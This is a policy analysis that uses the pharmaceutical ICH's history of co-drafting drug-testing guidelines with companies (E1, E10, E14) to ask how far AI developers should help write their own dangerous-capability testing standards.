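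LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Verifiers would compete for the developers' business, so one with a reputation for failing models could lose customers. Developers could therefore influence the results even if they had no part in writing the standard. A licensing authority could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but to detect the leniency it would probably have to retest some of the models itself.

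LawAI would require developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has an incentive to assess the risk properly. That incentive is weaker for disasters that would cost more than the insurer's assets, and dangerous-capability tests are largely about such disasters. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a common fund as an intermediary between the developer and the verifier.

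### Where the FINRA plan stands

Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues note a remaining concern about "composition drift", in which public members' own conflicts of interest gradually change the board's priorities.

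In July the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Bloomberg's sources, the plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in "jointly setting safety standards". That is closer to co-drafting than anything Hassabis proposed. The sources said the new regulator would report to the SEC, but Gadinis wrote in September that it would report to a Treasury official.

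The plan then stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation. Hess (2026) gave a similar account on 28 August in *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall*. Gold and Talcott (2026) report in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that a month later Trump said "there should be tremendous self-regulation". The accord he signed that day does not set up a common body to write tests.

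As of December 2026, the US has no AI equivalent of FINRA, though the accord may still lead to an industry-run standards organisation. Congress has rival ideas. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers one from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

### What each side predicts for drug testing

The ICH's record is long enough for these arguments to make predictions about it that could fail.

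If the supporters are right, tests should detect at least as many known hazards after companies contributed data and experts as they did before. Where a guideline dropped a test to save money, somebody should have shown that the test caught nothing the others would miss. Guidelines should also keep up with the science. (Willing compliance will be hard to see in the drug record, because a company that ignores a regulator's guideline puts its drug's approval at risk.)

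If the critics are right, we would expect most revisions to shorten studies, narrow scope and relax thresholds, without equal gains in detection. This pattern should be worst where only the companies held the relevant data. We would also expect requirements to loosen after causing trouble for the drafting companies' own products, and some costly rules to burden small firms while detecting little. Regulators and patient groups outside the process would likely be reluctant to accept the results.

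Both sides expect some tests to become cheaper, so a list of relaxed requirements would do little to show which side is right. It would be more useful to know whether anyone tried the old and new versions on known hazards before the change, and what they found. If the same council produced both rigorous and weakened standards with the same companies participating, the companies' presence can't explain the difference by itself, and the drafting procedures become a more likely explanation.

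## How do drug companies and regulators write testing guidelines together?

Company experts help draft the ICH's guidelines, but only the regulators can adopt them. Until reforms in 2012 and 2015, the industry associations had as many votes as the regulators on whether to accept a finished guideline.

### Why both sides wanted it

Before 1990, Europe, Japan and the United States each had their own requirements for drug tests, so a company that wanted to sell a drug in all three often had to repeat similar studies. According to the ICH's thirtieth-anniversary publication, the most urgent problem was stability testing, which shows how long a drug keeps in storage. The rules for testing effects on reproduction also differed.

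One industry association from each region joined the regulators as a founder: EFPIA for Europe, PhRMA for the United States and JPMA for Japan. EFPIA hosted the first meeting at its offices in Brussels.

*Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018) traces the council to companies' complaints that differing rules created trade barriers and made drugs more expensive to develop. Companies also wanted faster reviews. Regulators hoped to avoid duplicate experiments on people and animals, and to get new medicines to patients sooner. Governments had a commercial interest too, since common rules would open foreign markets to their own drug firms. IFPMA, the international federation of drug manufacturers, initially paid for the council's secretariat and housed it at its head office in Geneva.

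By 2021 the council had produced 67 guidelines. Of these, 24 concern quality (how to make and store a drug), 21 concern clinical trials, 15 concern safety tests in the laboratory and in animals, and 7 cover more than one of these areas.

### The procedure, step by step

Two bodies govern the council. The Assembly includes all the members and makes the main decisions. The smaller Management Committee runs operations and makes recommendations, and the three founding industry associations have permanent seats on it. The table combines the ICH's account of its procedure with a staff manual from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024).

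| Stage | What happens | What industry associations may do |
|---|---|---|
| Topic selection | Members and observers propose topics once a year; the Management Committee ranks them and the Assembly chooses | Propose topics and help rank them, but not vote if the Assembly can't agree |
| Concept paper | An informal working group sets out the problem, the scope and a timetable | Appoint experts, and often lead the group if they proposed the topic |
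| Step 1 | An expert working group writes a consensus draft | Draft, negotiate and sign |
| Step 2a | The whole Assembly agrees on the draft | Take part in the consensus |
| Step 2b | Regulators adopt it as a draft guideline for consultation | No vote |
| Step 3 | Regulators collect public comments and the working group revises the draft | Comment, and revise the text as members of the group |
| Step 4 | Regulators adopt the final guideline | No vote |
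| Step 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into effect at home | Support compliance, and report on how closely regulators follow the text |

Industry has the most influence early on, when topics are being chosen. The Management Committee adds up all its members' rankings, so industry associations can push a proposal up or down the list before the Assembly sees it. If the Assembly can't agree on a topic, only regulators may vote, but as of 2021 they had never needed to because the Assembly had started every topic by consensus. A proposal that industry disliked could therefore fail without a recorded vote against it. The policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed about AI worried most about this kind of agenda-setting.

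The concept paper sets the scope. If it leaves out a hazard, the expert working group has no mandate to add a test for it later. An accompanying business plan covers the costs and benefits of harmonising the topic. The people who write the concept paper usually join the working group later.

In that group, each founding regulator may have two experts, while other members generally have one. The leader of the drafting, called the rapporteur, doesn't count towards these limits. The rapporteur typically comes from the member that proposed the topic, so an industry association can lead the writing of a guideline for its own member companies' products. EFPIA held two rapporteur posts in September 2024 and had more than 60 experts in working groups. A PhRMA expert served for a time as rapporteur for a revision of the guideline on testing drugs for cancer risk.

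The groups work by consensus, mostly in week-long meetings twice a year. The ICH's anniversary publication credits some of the organization's success to informal talks, such as "sidebar conversations after hours" and evening meetings where members discuss how the groups are doing. Most committees probably reach agreement this way, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence of who conceded what.

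Before the FDA's expert signs the draft at Step 1, it goes through an internal group of senior FDA scientists and then to designated officials, who have two weeks to object. Step 2 separates the scientific agreement from the regulatory decision. Wiktorowicz and colleagues describe the Step 1 text as a "technical document" that regulators can turn into a draft guideline with or without changes.

Accounts differ on who signs at the end of Step 3. In the FDA's manual, every member's lead expert signs on behalf of their organisation, which would include the industry associations. But RAPS's *ICH Offers Updates on New Members*, a 2017 report from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes the "regulatory experts" signing off a guideline on residual solvents. An industry association could hold up a final text by refusing to sign if every member must sign, but would have to rely on persuasion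 if only regulators do. Either way, industry's experts help decide how to respond to public comments on the draft, including comments that criticise what they wrote.

At Step 5, regulators implement the guideline under their national law and practice. The FDA publishes it as one of its own guidance documents. The Swiss regulator treats a guideline as the state of the art in science and technology once it has passed Step 4, according to Swissmedic's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*.

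### The regulatory chair and the record of disagreement

The rapporteur now serves alongside a regulatory chair, an expert from a regulator on the Management Committee. The chair keeps the group to its agreed scope and timetable, reports conflicting views to the council's governing bodies, and deals with experts who disrupt the work. When the rapporteur comes from industry, the chair also convenes discussions for regulators only, so they can settle their own position or admit that they don't have one.

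The rapporteur and chair try to resolve disputes together. If they fail, the chair takes the matter to the Management Committee, where industry associations also have seats. The chair also decides, after consulting the rapporteur, when the group needs to document a significant disagreement.

That last rule is weaker than it may sound, because it leaves the decision to two people, one of whom may work for a drug company, and the FDA describes no duty to publish the result. If a regulator's toxicologist argued for a longer study and lost, a reader of the final guideline would want to know that and what evidence the other side offered. Under this rule, the objection might appear only in an internal document, or nowhere.

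### The reforms of 2012 and 2015

For most of the council's first 25 years, a Steering Committee chose the topics and settled the standards. Each regulator and each industry association had two representatives on it. Wiktorowicz and colleagues call this "co-decision-making". Their study draws on documents and 26 interviews, conducted between 2007 and 2017, with people at regulators, the ICH secretariat and related bodies. This is good evidence of how the council worked, but it doesn't measure whether co-decision-making made the guidelines miss more hazards.

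Critics objected that industry representatives were chairing committees that set regulatory standards. In 2012 the council allowed only regulators to chair them. It also adopted new governance principles that gave regulators the final say over guidelines because they are responsible for public health. Wiktorowicz and colleagues instead date the end of equal voting to the 2015 reforms. Perhaps the council agreed on the principle in 2012 and added it to its formal rules in 2015.

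Secrecy was another complaint. Gaffney (2013) pointed out in *ICH Looks to Increase Transparency of its Activities, Processes* that the council released no minutes, transcripts or webcasts and held its meetings around the world, so only well-connected companies could easily follow its work. RAPS's *ICH Takes Major Step Toward Increased Transparency* reported that the council agreed that year to publish its agendas, reports of Steering Committee meetings and the work plans of its expert groups. The council also issued an 82-page manual of its procedures. These were real improvements, but the work plans show when a group will meet and don't record what its members argued about.

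The larger reform came on 23 October 2015, when the council became a non-profit association under Swiss law. The Assembly replaced the Steering Committee as the main decision-making body, and membership opened to regulators from other countries and to more industry associations. Wiktorowicz and colleagues describe the two sides as holding equal seats, but that no longer matched the membership by June 2021, which included twelve regulators and six industry associations. The council had 25 members and 43 observers by June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026).

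The reform also aimed to make the council less dependent on industry money. Lindström-Gommers (2016), the European Commission official who chaired the Assembly, explains in her presentation *ICH Reform* that all members would pay fees. A year after the reform, the Assembly had not yet set these fees, and the permanent members of the Management Committee were still covering the costs. The council has since moved to membership fees. Industry associations still pay as members, but the council no longer relies on a trade federation to fund and house its staff.

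The reforms mostly changed who votes, who pays and what the public can see. They changed the drafting much less. Company experts still help write the concept paper and the first draft, and still take part in the revision. A regulator that dislikes the finished text can refuse to adopt it at Step 4, but this would mean rejecting several years of work that its own experts signed. Regulators presumably do that rarely, so most of the protection has to come from what their experts insist on during Step 1.

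### Why a finished guideline is hard to change

The FDA normally lets its reviewing offices propose substantive changes to a guidance document before publication, including significant changes of policy. But once the members of ICH have signed off on a guideline, ICH rules allow the agency to make only minor editorial changes, such as corrections to spelling, punctuation and formatting. Anything more significant needs fresh approval from every party. The FDA has already approved the text as a member of the ICH Assembly by the time its ordinary clearance process begins.

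Because of this lock-in, an FDA specialist who first reads the guideline during the ordinary clearance process is too late to influence it. Under the manual, the FDA's representatives should therefore identify at the start which offices need a say, and consult them as the draft develops.

The council also checks whether regulators follow its guidelines. In 2018 it hired the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a research group in London, to survey regulators and about 30 companies. The survey counted a guideline as adequately implemented if the regulator made no modifications or only justified ones, defined as those that "do not increase regulatory burden". By that definition, a regulator that adds a useful test has implemented the guideline inadequately. The European Medicines Agency's page *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration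 of Pharmaceuticals* reports that European regulators did well in a similar survey in 2024, with no unjustified modifications.

A good argument for this strictness is that harmonisation achieves little if each country adds its own requirements, because companies then have to run different studies for different markets again. It can also protect a rigorous guideline, since a company that lost the argument in Geneva can't lobby a single government to weaken the text before publication. But it protects a weak guideline equally well. If new evidence shows that a test misses a hazard, the first regulator to notice has to persuade all the others before it can change the common text.

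In practice, a powerful regulator can still depart from ICH guidelines. Wiktorowicz and colleagues found that the FDA kept its own format for companies' periodic safety reports on drugs already on sale, and made companies apply for a waiver if they wanted to use the ICH version. A smaller regulator, which may have joined ICH partly to attract companies, would find it harder to do this.

### Who had no seat

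Patients had no seat at the founding. Fernand Sauer, who then represented the European Commission, recalls in the anniversary publication that the founding regulators thought the World Health Organization (WHO) was best placed to speak for patients' collective needs. WHO became a permanent observer, which let it speak but not vote. International patient organisations can now apply to be observers too. Ordinary observers may attend the Assembly, but they can't vote and have no automatic right to appoint experts to working groups.

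Academic researchers and local trade associations have no direct part in the drafting and contribute mainly through public consultation at Step 3. By then the scope is fixed and a consensus draft exists, and they can comment only if they notice that the consultation is open. Regulators outside the founding regions did not serve as experts in working groups until 2011. Of the 759 experts in working groups in May 2021, only five came from outside the council's members and observers.

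Defenders of this arrangement point out that the guidelines are very technical and that it would be hard to assemble patients who represent the whole world. These are fair reasons not to put a patient on every working group, but less convincing reasons to leave patients out of decisions about topics or acceptable risk. Sauer notes that patients' representatives became full members of several European Medicines Agency committees, including the one that assesses drug risks. The objection doesn't apply to academic scientists, who often know as much about a test as the companies' experts do.

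Money is another obstacle, because members and observers pay their own way to meetings. After 2015, an industry association could apply for membership only if it had attended at least three meetings in the previous two years. A large trade association can afford to attend much more easily than a patient group or a university department.

### The case of Good Clinical Practice

The best-known dispute about the missing seats is over Good Clinical Practice, or E6, the guideline on how to design, run, document and report clinical trials. One contributor to the ICH's anniversary publication suggests that E6 has done more for health than any other ICH guideline, because it standardised trials worldwide and perhaps also strengthened patients' position when doctors ask for their consent.

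The council published E6 in 1996 for trials that would produce data for regulators, but E6 states that its principles "may also be applied to other clinical investigations". Japan made it a ministerial ordinance, which both researchers and companies have to follow if they want to use a trial to get a drug approved. So rules that regulators and companies had negotiated for company trials came to govern researchers who had taken no part in the negotiation.

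Academic trialists complained that E6 was burdensome and that too little evidence supported its requirements. A large company has staff to handle the paperwork, while a hospital team comparing two old, cheap drugs may not. *Stakeholders’ views on the most and least helpful aspects*, a study of what users wanted from the next revision, collects the published criticisms:

- E6 was inflexible.
- Researchers couldn't tell how it applied to trials outside the approval process.
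- It was hard to follow in low- and middle-income countries.
- The council had been neither open nor inclusive enough in writing it.

The council could answer that it intended E6 for trials that support a drug application, and that some of the burden came from people applying it elsewhere. This is only a partial defence, because the council itself invited such use in the guideline. In 2016 the council added material meant to make trials more efficient and to reflect newer technology, but it left the original text in place, and critics then found inconsistencies between the two. *Survey Results and Recommendations from Japanese Stakeholders for Good Clinical Practice Renovation* notes that the original text had gone about 25 years without a complete overhaul by the time of the full revision.

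The council set out a plan for renovating E6 in 2017 and began the third revision in 2019. This time it committed to involving outsiders from the start. The European Medicines Agency held a workshop with patients' and health professionals' groups in June 2020, long before a final draft existed. *Stakeholders’ recommendations for revising Good Clinical Practice* describes how the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership founded by Duke University and the FDA, ran its own project to find out which parts of E6 most needed changing.

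Regulators adopted the new version, E6(R3), in January 2025. According to Swissmedic, it consists of general principles and annexes with details for different types of trial. This structure addresses the complaint that one set of rules had to fit every trial. Less than two years after adoption, it is still unclear whether the new version has made academic trials easier to run.

The outsiders were heard earlier, but they had no vote and no right to sign the draft. The European Medicines Agency calls the approach a pilot, so the council may not repeat it for other guidelines. Still, the criticism changed both the text and the way the council wrote it. This took a long time, even though the critics were doctors and scientists who dealt with the guideline every day. A guideline that was too lax instead of too burdensome would mostly harm future patients, who would have no daily reminder that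 something was wrong.

### Do the guidelines bring medicines to patients sooner?

Supporters credit the ICH with ending duplicate studies, reducing animal use and getting medicines to patients faster. The first benefit is fairly easy to believe, since a company can now use one set of data for applications in many countries. Using fewer animals is also a gain, provided the smaller set of tests still detects the same hazards.

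Some data support the claim about speed. *Harmonizing health* (Dangy-Caye, Mousset and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 14 multinational drug companies to study the submission lag in ten markets in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. This lag is the time between a new drug's first approval anywhere in the world and the company's application in a given country. The paper compares the median lag before each country became involved with the ICH with the median lag in 2022.

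| Market | Change in median submission lag |
|---|---|
| China | 622 days shorter |
| Brazil | 289 days shorter |
| Indonesia | 279 days shorter |
| Taiwan | 73 days shorter |
| Saudi Arabia | 71 days shorter |
| South Korea | 63% longer |

The lag also grew in some other markets, generally by 15% or less.

The authors work for Sanofi, a large French drug company, and for CIRS, the group that the ICH hired for its survey of regulators. Sanofi gave the study at least its employees' time, and drug companies supplied the data on submission times. Companies are the obvious source for such data, and the authors did report the unfavourable result for South Korea. But both employers have reasons to want the ICH to look useful. EFPIA's *Harmonizing health*, a guest blog by three of the study's authors, praises the ICH as a "co-creation model" and argues that industry should keep its voice in it.

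A bigger problem is that the study can't separate the effect of the ICH from other changes. When China joined in 2017, it was also starting to accept foreign trial data and shortening its reviews of planned trials, and either reform could have cut the lag by itself. The authors acknowledge that countries may join the ICH because they are already improving their regulators.

Figures from other countries also suggest that common guidelines are only part of the explanation. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* gives 2022 submission lags of 66 days for the European Medicines Agency and 71 for Japan, but 205 for Canada and 270 for Switzerland. Yet Canada and Switzerland have taken part in the ICH as observers or members since 1990. Companies probably apply first in the markets where they expect to earn the most.

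If the ICH does shorten the wait, patients benefit when the drug is good. Wiktorowicz and colleagues cite an estimate that only one new drug in nine is a significant advance on existing treatments. But submission lag doesn't show whether the tests catch dangerous drugs. A guideline that dropped a necessary safety study could also shorten the lag, because companies would have less to do before applying.

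## Which drug-testing standards stayed rigorous?

Three ICH guidelines look like good candidates. E1 (1994) covers how many patients should take a drug before approval, E10 (2000) covers what to compare a new drug with, and E14 (2005) covers drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm. E14 is the strictest, and regulators later accepted a much cheaper way to meet it, apparently without losing much ability to detect dangerous drugs. E10's reasoning is demanding, but it leaves companies a lot of discretion. E1's minimum patient numbers are clear but rather low. Company experts helped draft all three, at a time when industry associations still had as many votes as the regulators.

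### E1: how many patients are enough?

ICH's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1994), known as E1, applies to drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people to take the drug, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for at least a year. FDA's *Guideline on Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), the notice that introduced E1 in the United States, mentions public comments on an earlier draft but doesn't record what companies asked for. Presumably they wanted small, short trials, which cost less and get a drug to market sooner.

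The figure of 100 patients has a statistical basis. Suppose that a drug causes a serious side effect in a fraction $p$ of the people who take it for a year. If patients are independent of each other, the chance that none of $n$ patients has the side effect is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

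$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the "rule of three", if 100 patients take a drug for a year and none has a serious side effect, the true yearly risk is probably no more than 3%, which is the figure in E1.

A 3% bound isn't very reassuring, because a clean trial is still consistent with the drug harming up to 30,000 of every million people who take it for a year. A side effect that affects one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a trial of 100 patients. E1 doesn't explain why 3% is acceptable, and describes the choice of 100 as largely a judgement based on the odds of detection and "practical considerations".

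The guideline allows exceptions. Companies should study more patients if animal tests or related drugs suggest a delayed harm, or if the drug's benefit is small. They may study fewer if few people have the disease. The regulators also kept some differences. Japan accepted as few as 500 people in total because it required monitoring after approval, and the European regulators let companies submit the one-year data after approval.

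*Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) checked E1 against the EU's public assessment reports for new drugs approved from 2000 to 2010. Of 84 drugs for long-term use, 69 met the six-month recommendation, and 67 met the one-year recommendation and had been studied in at least 1,000 people in total, or about 80% in each case. Only four drugs demonstrably had fewer than 100 patients studied for a year, while the reports on ten others gave no reliable figure.

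Many companies went well beyond the minimum. For 25 of the 84 drugs, more than 1,000 patients had taken the drug for a year, so E1 probably didn't lead to much extra testing in those cases. It may not have led to much in 1994 either. Duijnhoven and colleagues cite an older British study of successful applications from 1987 to 1989, in which the median drug had data on 1,480 people, almost exactly the total E1 later adopted. E1 seems to have turned existing practice into a rule, which is what the former congressional staffer thought large AI companies might want from the law.

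Duijnhoven and colleagues, who worked at Dutch universities and for Dutch and British regulators, think too few patients are studied long-term and suggest a target of 1,000 to 1,500. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, sees the small numbers as a sign of regulators' low standards.

However, larger trials would delay useful drugs, and even a much higher minimum number of patients would miss some harms. Researchers estimated that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, from a starting rate of about 36 per 10,000 patients. A trial would need roughly 30,000 patients in each group to detect that increase. Studies after approval are a more practical way to find such an effect, but that doesn't justify settling for 100 patients when looking for more common harms.

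E1 is therefore more explicit than strict. That still has some value, because outsiders could check compliance by counting patients and could see that ten assessment reports lacked the number they needed.

### E10: could the trial have given a different answer?

E10 is mainly meant to prevent the approval of drugs that don't work. A company can compare its new drug with a placebo or with a drug that already has a good record. If it chooses the established drug, it often runs a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show only that the new drug is not much worse.

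Two drugs will also look alike if neither of them worked in the trial. If many patients in an antidepressant trial forget to take their pills and others don't have depression, the established drug can do as little for them as an inert new pill, and the company will report no difference. FDA's *E10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". Without it, a finding of "no difference" provides almost no evidence about whether the new drug works.

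Companies have more incentive to be careful in a placebo trial than in a non-inferiority trial. Careless work tends to hide the benefit a company hopes to show in a placebo trial, but it can help a useless drug pass a non-inferiority trial.

E10 addresses this by requiring the company to establish assay sensitivity. Before the trial, the company should show that similar trials regularly distinguished the established drug from a placebo. The new trial should closely match those trials in its patients, the other treatments it allows and the outcomes it measures. The company also has to set a margin in advance, which is the largest amount by which the new drug may fall short of the established one.

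The margin can't be larger than the smallest benefit over placebo that the established drug reliably gives. Otherwise, a new drug that doesn't work at all could pass. For example, if a blood-pressure drug reliably lowers pressure by 6 points more than placebo, a sugar pill could pass a trial with a margin of 8 points. The margin should usually be smaller than that limit, particularly where the outcome is death and doctors would want the new drug to keep much of the old one's benefit.

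For some conditions, no reliable $E$ exists. Drugs for depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies often fail to beat placebo even in well-controlled trials, although many other trials show that they work. E10 concludes that in such cases the new drug has to beat its comparator. A company can also run a trial that compares the new drug, the established drug and a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial has directly demonstrated its assay sensitivity.

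Statisticians in the industry objected to much of this. EFSPI (2024), their European federation, criticises E10 for a bias towards placebo controls and for being too vague about the margin and the interpretation of assay sensitivity. It also argues that placebo trials are becoming harder to run now that most diseases have an effective treatment, and that E10's alternative designs don't resolve the ethical problem of withholding effective treatment. One alternative gives every patient the standard treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo. This works for a drug meant to supplement existing treatment, but is less useful for one meant to replace it.

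Although the ethical objection to using a placebo is serious, a trial without one can't establish whether a new drug works unless the company can show that the trial would have exposed a useless drug.

EFSPI is also right that E10 is vague. It doesn't explain how to calculate a margin, and it expressly leaves each region's legal requirements unchanged. A company could still propose a generous margin, and the regulator would have to notice. E10 is rigorous because the company has to supply evidence that its test could have produced an unfavorable result.

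### E14: drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm

The QT interval, measured on a recording of the heart's electrical activity called an electrocardiogram (ECG), is the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to discharge and recharge with each beat. It lasts roughly 400 milliseconds (ms) in a healthy adult. It gets shorter as the heart beats faster, so researchers adjust it for heart rate and call the result QTc. Drugs that lengthen the interval can set off torsade de pointes, a heart rhythm disturbance that can cause sudden death. Several drugs left the market in the 1990s because of it.

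Torsade is so rare that trials hardly ever observe a case. Even if none occurred among 1,500 patients, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 500 by the rule of three. E14 therefore uses the QT interval as a warning sign and calls for a dedicated trial, the thorough QT study, usually in healthy volunteers. A typical study has four groups: a normal dose of the new drug, a much higher dose, a placebo, and a positive control, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin.

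ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) puts the threshold of regulatory concern at around 5 ms, because drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 ms or less on average don't appear to cause torsade. The pass mark takes account of measurement error. A study is negative only if the upper bound of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the drug's largest average effect is below 10 ms. If $d$ is the measured effect and $s$ its standard error, the drug passes when

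$$d + 1.645\,s < 10$$

The measured effect must be under 6.7 ms when the standard error is 2 ms, and under 5.1 ms when it is 3 ms. So a company that runs a small or noisy study makes it harder for its own drug to pass.

A study can be precise but insensitive, for example because the staff recorded the ECGs at the wrong times. To guard against this, the study includes a positive control, a drug that should lengthen the QT interval by about 5 ms, close to the threshold of concern. The study has to detect that effect. ICH's *E14 Questions and Answers* (2012) requires evidence of assay sensitivity before a regulator accepts a negative result.

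Under E14, a company can go back to the usual ECG checks in later trials if its study is negative, but it needs many more ECGs, including from patients at higher risk, if the study is positive. Regulators may delay or refuse approval if the company doesn't assess the QT risk adequately.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

FDA's June 2004 draft, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential*, proposed an upper bound of 8 ms, derived from placebo data in five thorough QT studies, and asked for comments on it. The final bound was 10 ms.

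The change made the standard meaningfully easier to pass. In a study with a standard error of 2 ms, a drug whose true effect is 8 ms would have passed about 5% of the time under the draft and about 26% under the final text, ignoring the effect of having several measurement times.

*Draft Guidance on E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2004), FDA's list of the comments it received, includes at least eight companies, a joint submission from trade groups for imaging agents, and only one academic institute. The list doesn't show who asked for 10 ms, so it can't establish whether the companies were responsible. The final text justifies 10 ms as reasonable assurance that the average effect is no greater than around 5 ms, and doesn't mention the earlier 8 ms.

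Another dispute was about whether laboratory and animal tests could replace the human study. The draft let regions that trusted such tests modify their recommendations for testing in people. *Comments on S7B Step 2 Revision* (2004), a submission about the companion guideline on laboratory and animal tests, complained that E14 would require a thorough QT study for every new drug and leave the other tests without any regulatory value. The final version kept laboratory and animal results only as one factor that could reduce the need for a human study. Although it was more lenient than the draft on the number, it was somewhat stricter here, adding that a company might need extra ECGs even after a negative study in people if the laboratory and animal results were strongly alarming.

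### Is E14 too sensitive?

The main complaint about E14 is that it flags too many harmless drugs. The study uses the largest average effect among several time points, which tends to be too high because the measurements are noisy. In a slide presentation, FDA staff called the threshold very sensitive, equal to a rise of only about 2% in the QT interval, and described the study as very expensive.

*New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues*, by FDA scientists, acknowledges that the 2005 methods lacked specificity and that companies dropped drugs as a result, sometimes unnecessarily. That admission is more persuasive than the same complaint from a company, though it doesn't show how many useful drugs patients lost. EFPIA later raised a related worry about laboratory tests, arguing that false alarms could stop a molecule's development before the company had discussed it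 with a regulator.

A positive thorough QT study doesn't formally ban a drug, and E14 states that such a result doesn't prove that the drug causes arrhythmias. A company may still decide that further testing and a warning label would ruin the drug's prospects.

### How a cheaper method won acceptance

Companies already gave rising doses of each new drug to small groups of volunteers in their first human trials. If those trials could also show whether a drug prolongs the QT interval, most companies could skip the separate study.

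The idea was to pair each ECG with the concentration of the drug in the volunteer's blood at that moment, and to fit a curve, in the simplest case a straight line:

$$\text{change in QTc} = a + bC$$

Here $C$ is the concentration and $b$ is the slope. A thorough QT study estimates the average at each time point separately, so it needs many people to make each average precise. Fitting the line uses all the measurements together, so it may require far fewer people.

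Two research consortia, one of drug companies and one devoted to cardiac safety, tested this in the IQ-CSRC study, which they planned with the FDA. *The IQ-CSRC Prospective Clinical Phase 1 Study*, published before the trial, describes the plan to use six marketed drugs, five known to lengthen the QT interval and one known not to.

*Results From the IQ‐CSRC Prospective Study Support Replacement of the Thorough QT* (Darpo, Benson and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of 20 healthy volunteers, each of whom went through three treatment periods. Nine people received each drug and six received a placebo. Those on a drug took a lower dose on the first day and a higher dose on the second. For the five drugs known to lengthen the QT interval, the lower dose was meant to lengthen it by about 9–12 ms.

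The researchers had fixed the criteria beforehand. Identifying a positive drug required a statistically significant slope and an upper bound above 10 ms at the lower dose. Clearing the negative drug required an upper bound below 10 ms at the higher dose.

| Drug | Main use | Known QT effect? | Largest average effect at the higher dose | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ondansetron | Nausea | Yes | 10.2 ms | Yes |
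| Dolasetron | Nausea | Yes | 12.2 ms | Yes |
| Quinine | Malaria | Yes | 22.1 ms | Yes |
| Dofetilide | Irregular heartbeat | Yes | 24.5 ms | Yes |
| Moxifloxacin | Bacterial infections | Yes | 33.4 ms | Yes |
| Levocetirizine | Allergies | No | 3.1 ms | Yes |

Six correct answers out of six is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. With no misses among five positive drugs, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar drugs that the method would miss is $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or about 45%. This uses the exact equation behind the rule of three because the $3/n$ shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers.

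To get a better idea of the error rate, researchers simulated 25,000 small studies using data from five thorough QT studies. With nine people on the drug and six on placebo, the method missed moxifloxacin in about 1–5% of the simulated studies. It missed ketoconazole, an antifungal drug with a peak effect of only 7.6 ms, in about 25–30% of them. So the cheaper method seems good at detecting drugs with a clear effect but much less reliable near the threshold, at least with so few volunteers. Many first human trials include more than nine people on the drug, which should help.

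Early trials also rarely include a positive control. Supporters of the new method argued that high doses could make up for this. If drug levels in volunteers' blood go far above what patients will reach and the QT interval still barely moves, the trial is less likely to have missed an effect at normal doses. They accepted that a trial that can't reach such levels might still need a positive control. They also proposed keeping the 10 ms limit at the highest concentration patients are likely to experience.

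Regulators, companies and academics discussed the results at the FDA in December 2014, according to *Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015). The council approved the revision on 10 December 2015, according to EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022). The revision allowed companies to use the concentration method in place of a thorough QT study.

Whether this weakened E14 depends on how many borderline drugs now get through and how much harm they do. The 2005 guideline calls the evidence on drugs with effects between about 5 and 20 ms inconclusive, although some of them have caused arrhythmias. But the companies that wanted a cheaper test first tried it on drugs with known effects, using criteria they had agreed with a regulator and could have failed to meet. That is much better evidence than an assurance that the new method is just as good.

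### What the three guidelines have in common

Each of the guidelines makes it possible to judge how much evidence a clean result provides. Under E1, anyone can calculate that if none of 100 patients has a serious side effect, the risk of one could still be 3%. E10 and E14 also call for evidence that the particular trial could have detected the effect it was testing for.

E14 and E10 also make uncertainty count against the company. Under E14, a noisier study makes it harder to pass, and under E10, a company that can't show its trial's assay sensitivity can't rely on a finding of "no difference". E1 does this less well, because if a company tests only the minimum number of patients, uncertainty about harms too rare to show up among them doesn't count against it.

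Regulators' access to evidence may also matter. By 2015, an FDA team had independently analysed close to 400 thorough QT studies, so the agency could judge the companies' cheaper method against its own experience. E1 was written with less evidence. It described the information about how side effects develop over time as incomplete and asked for more research.

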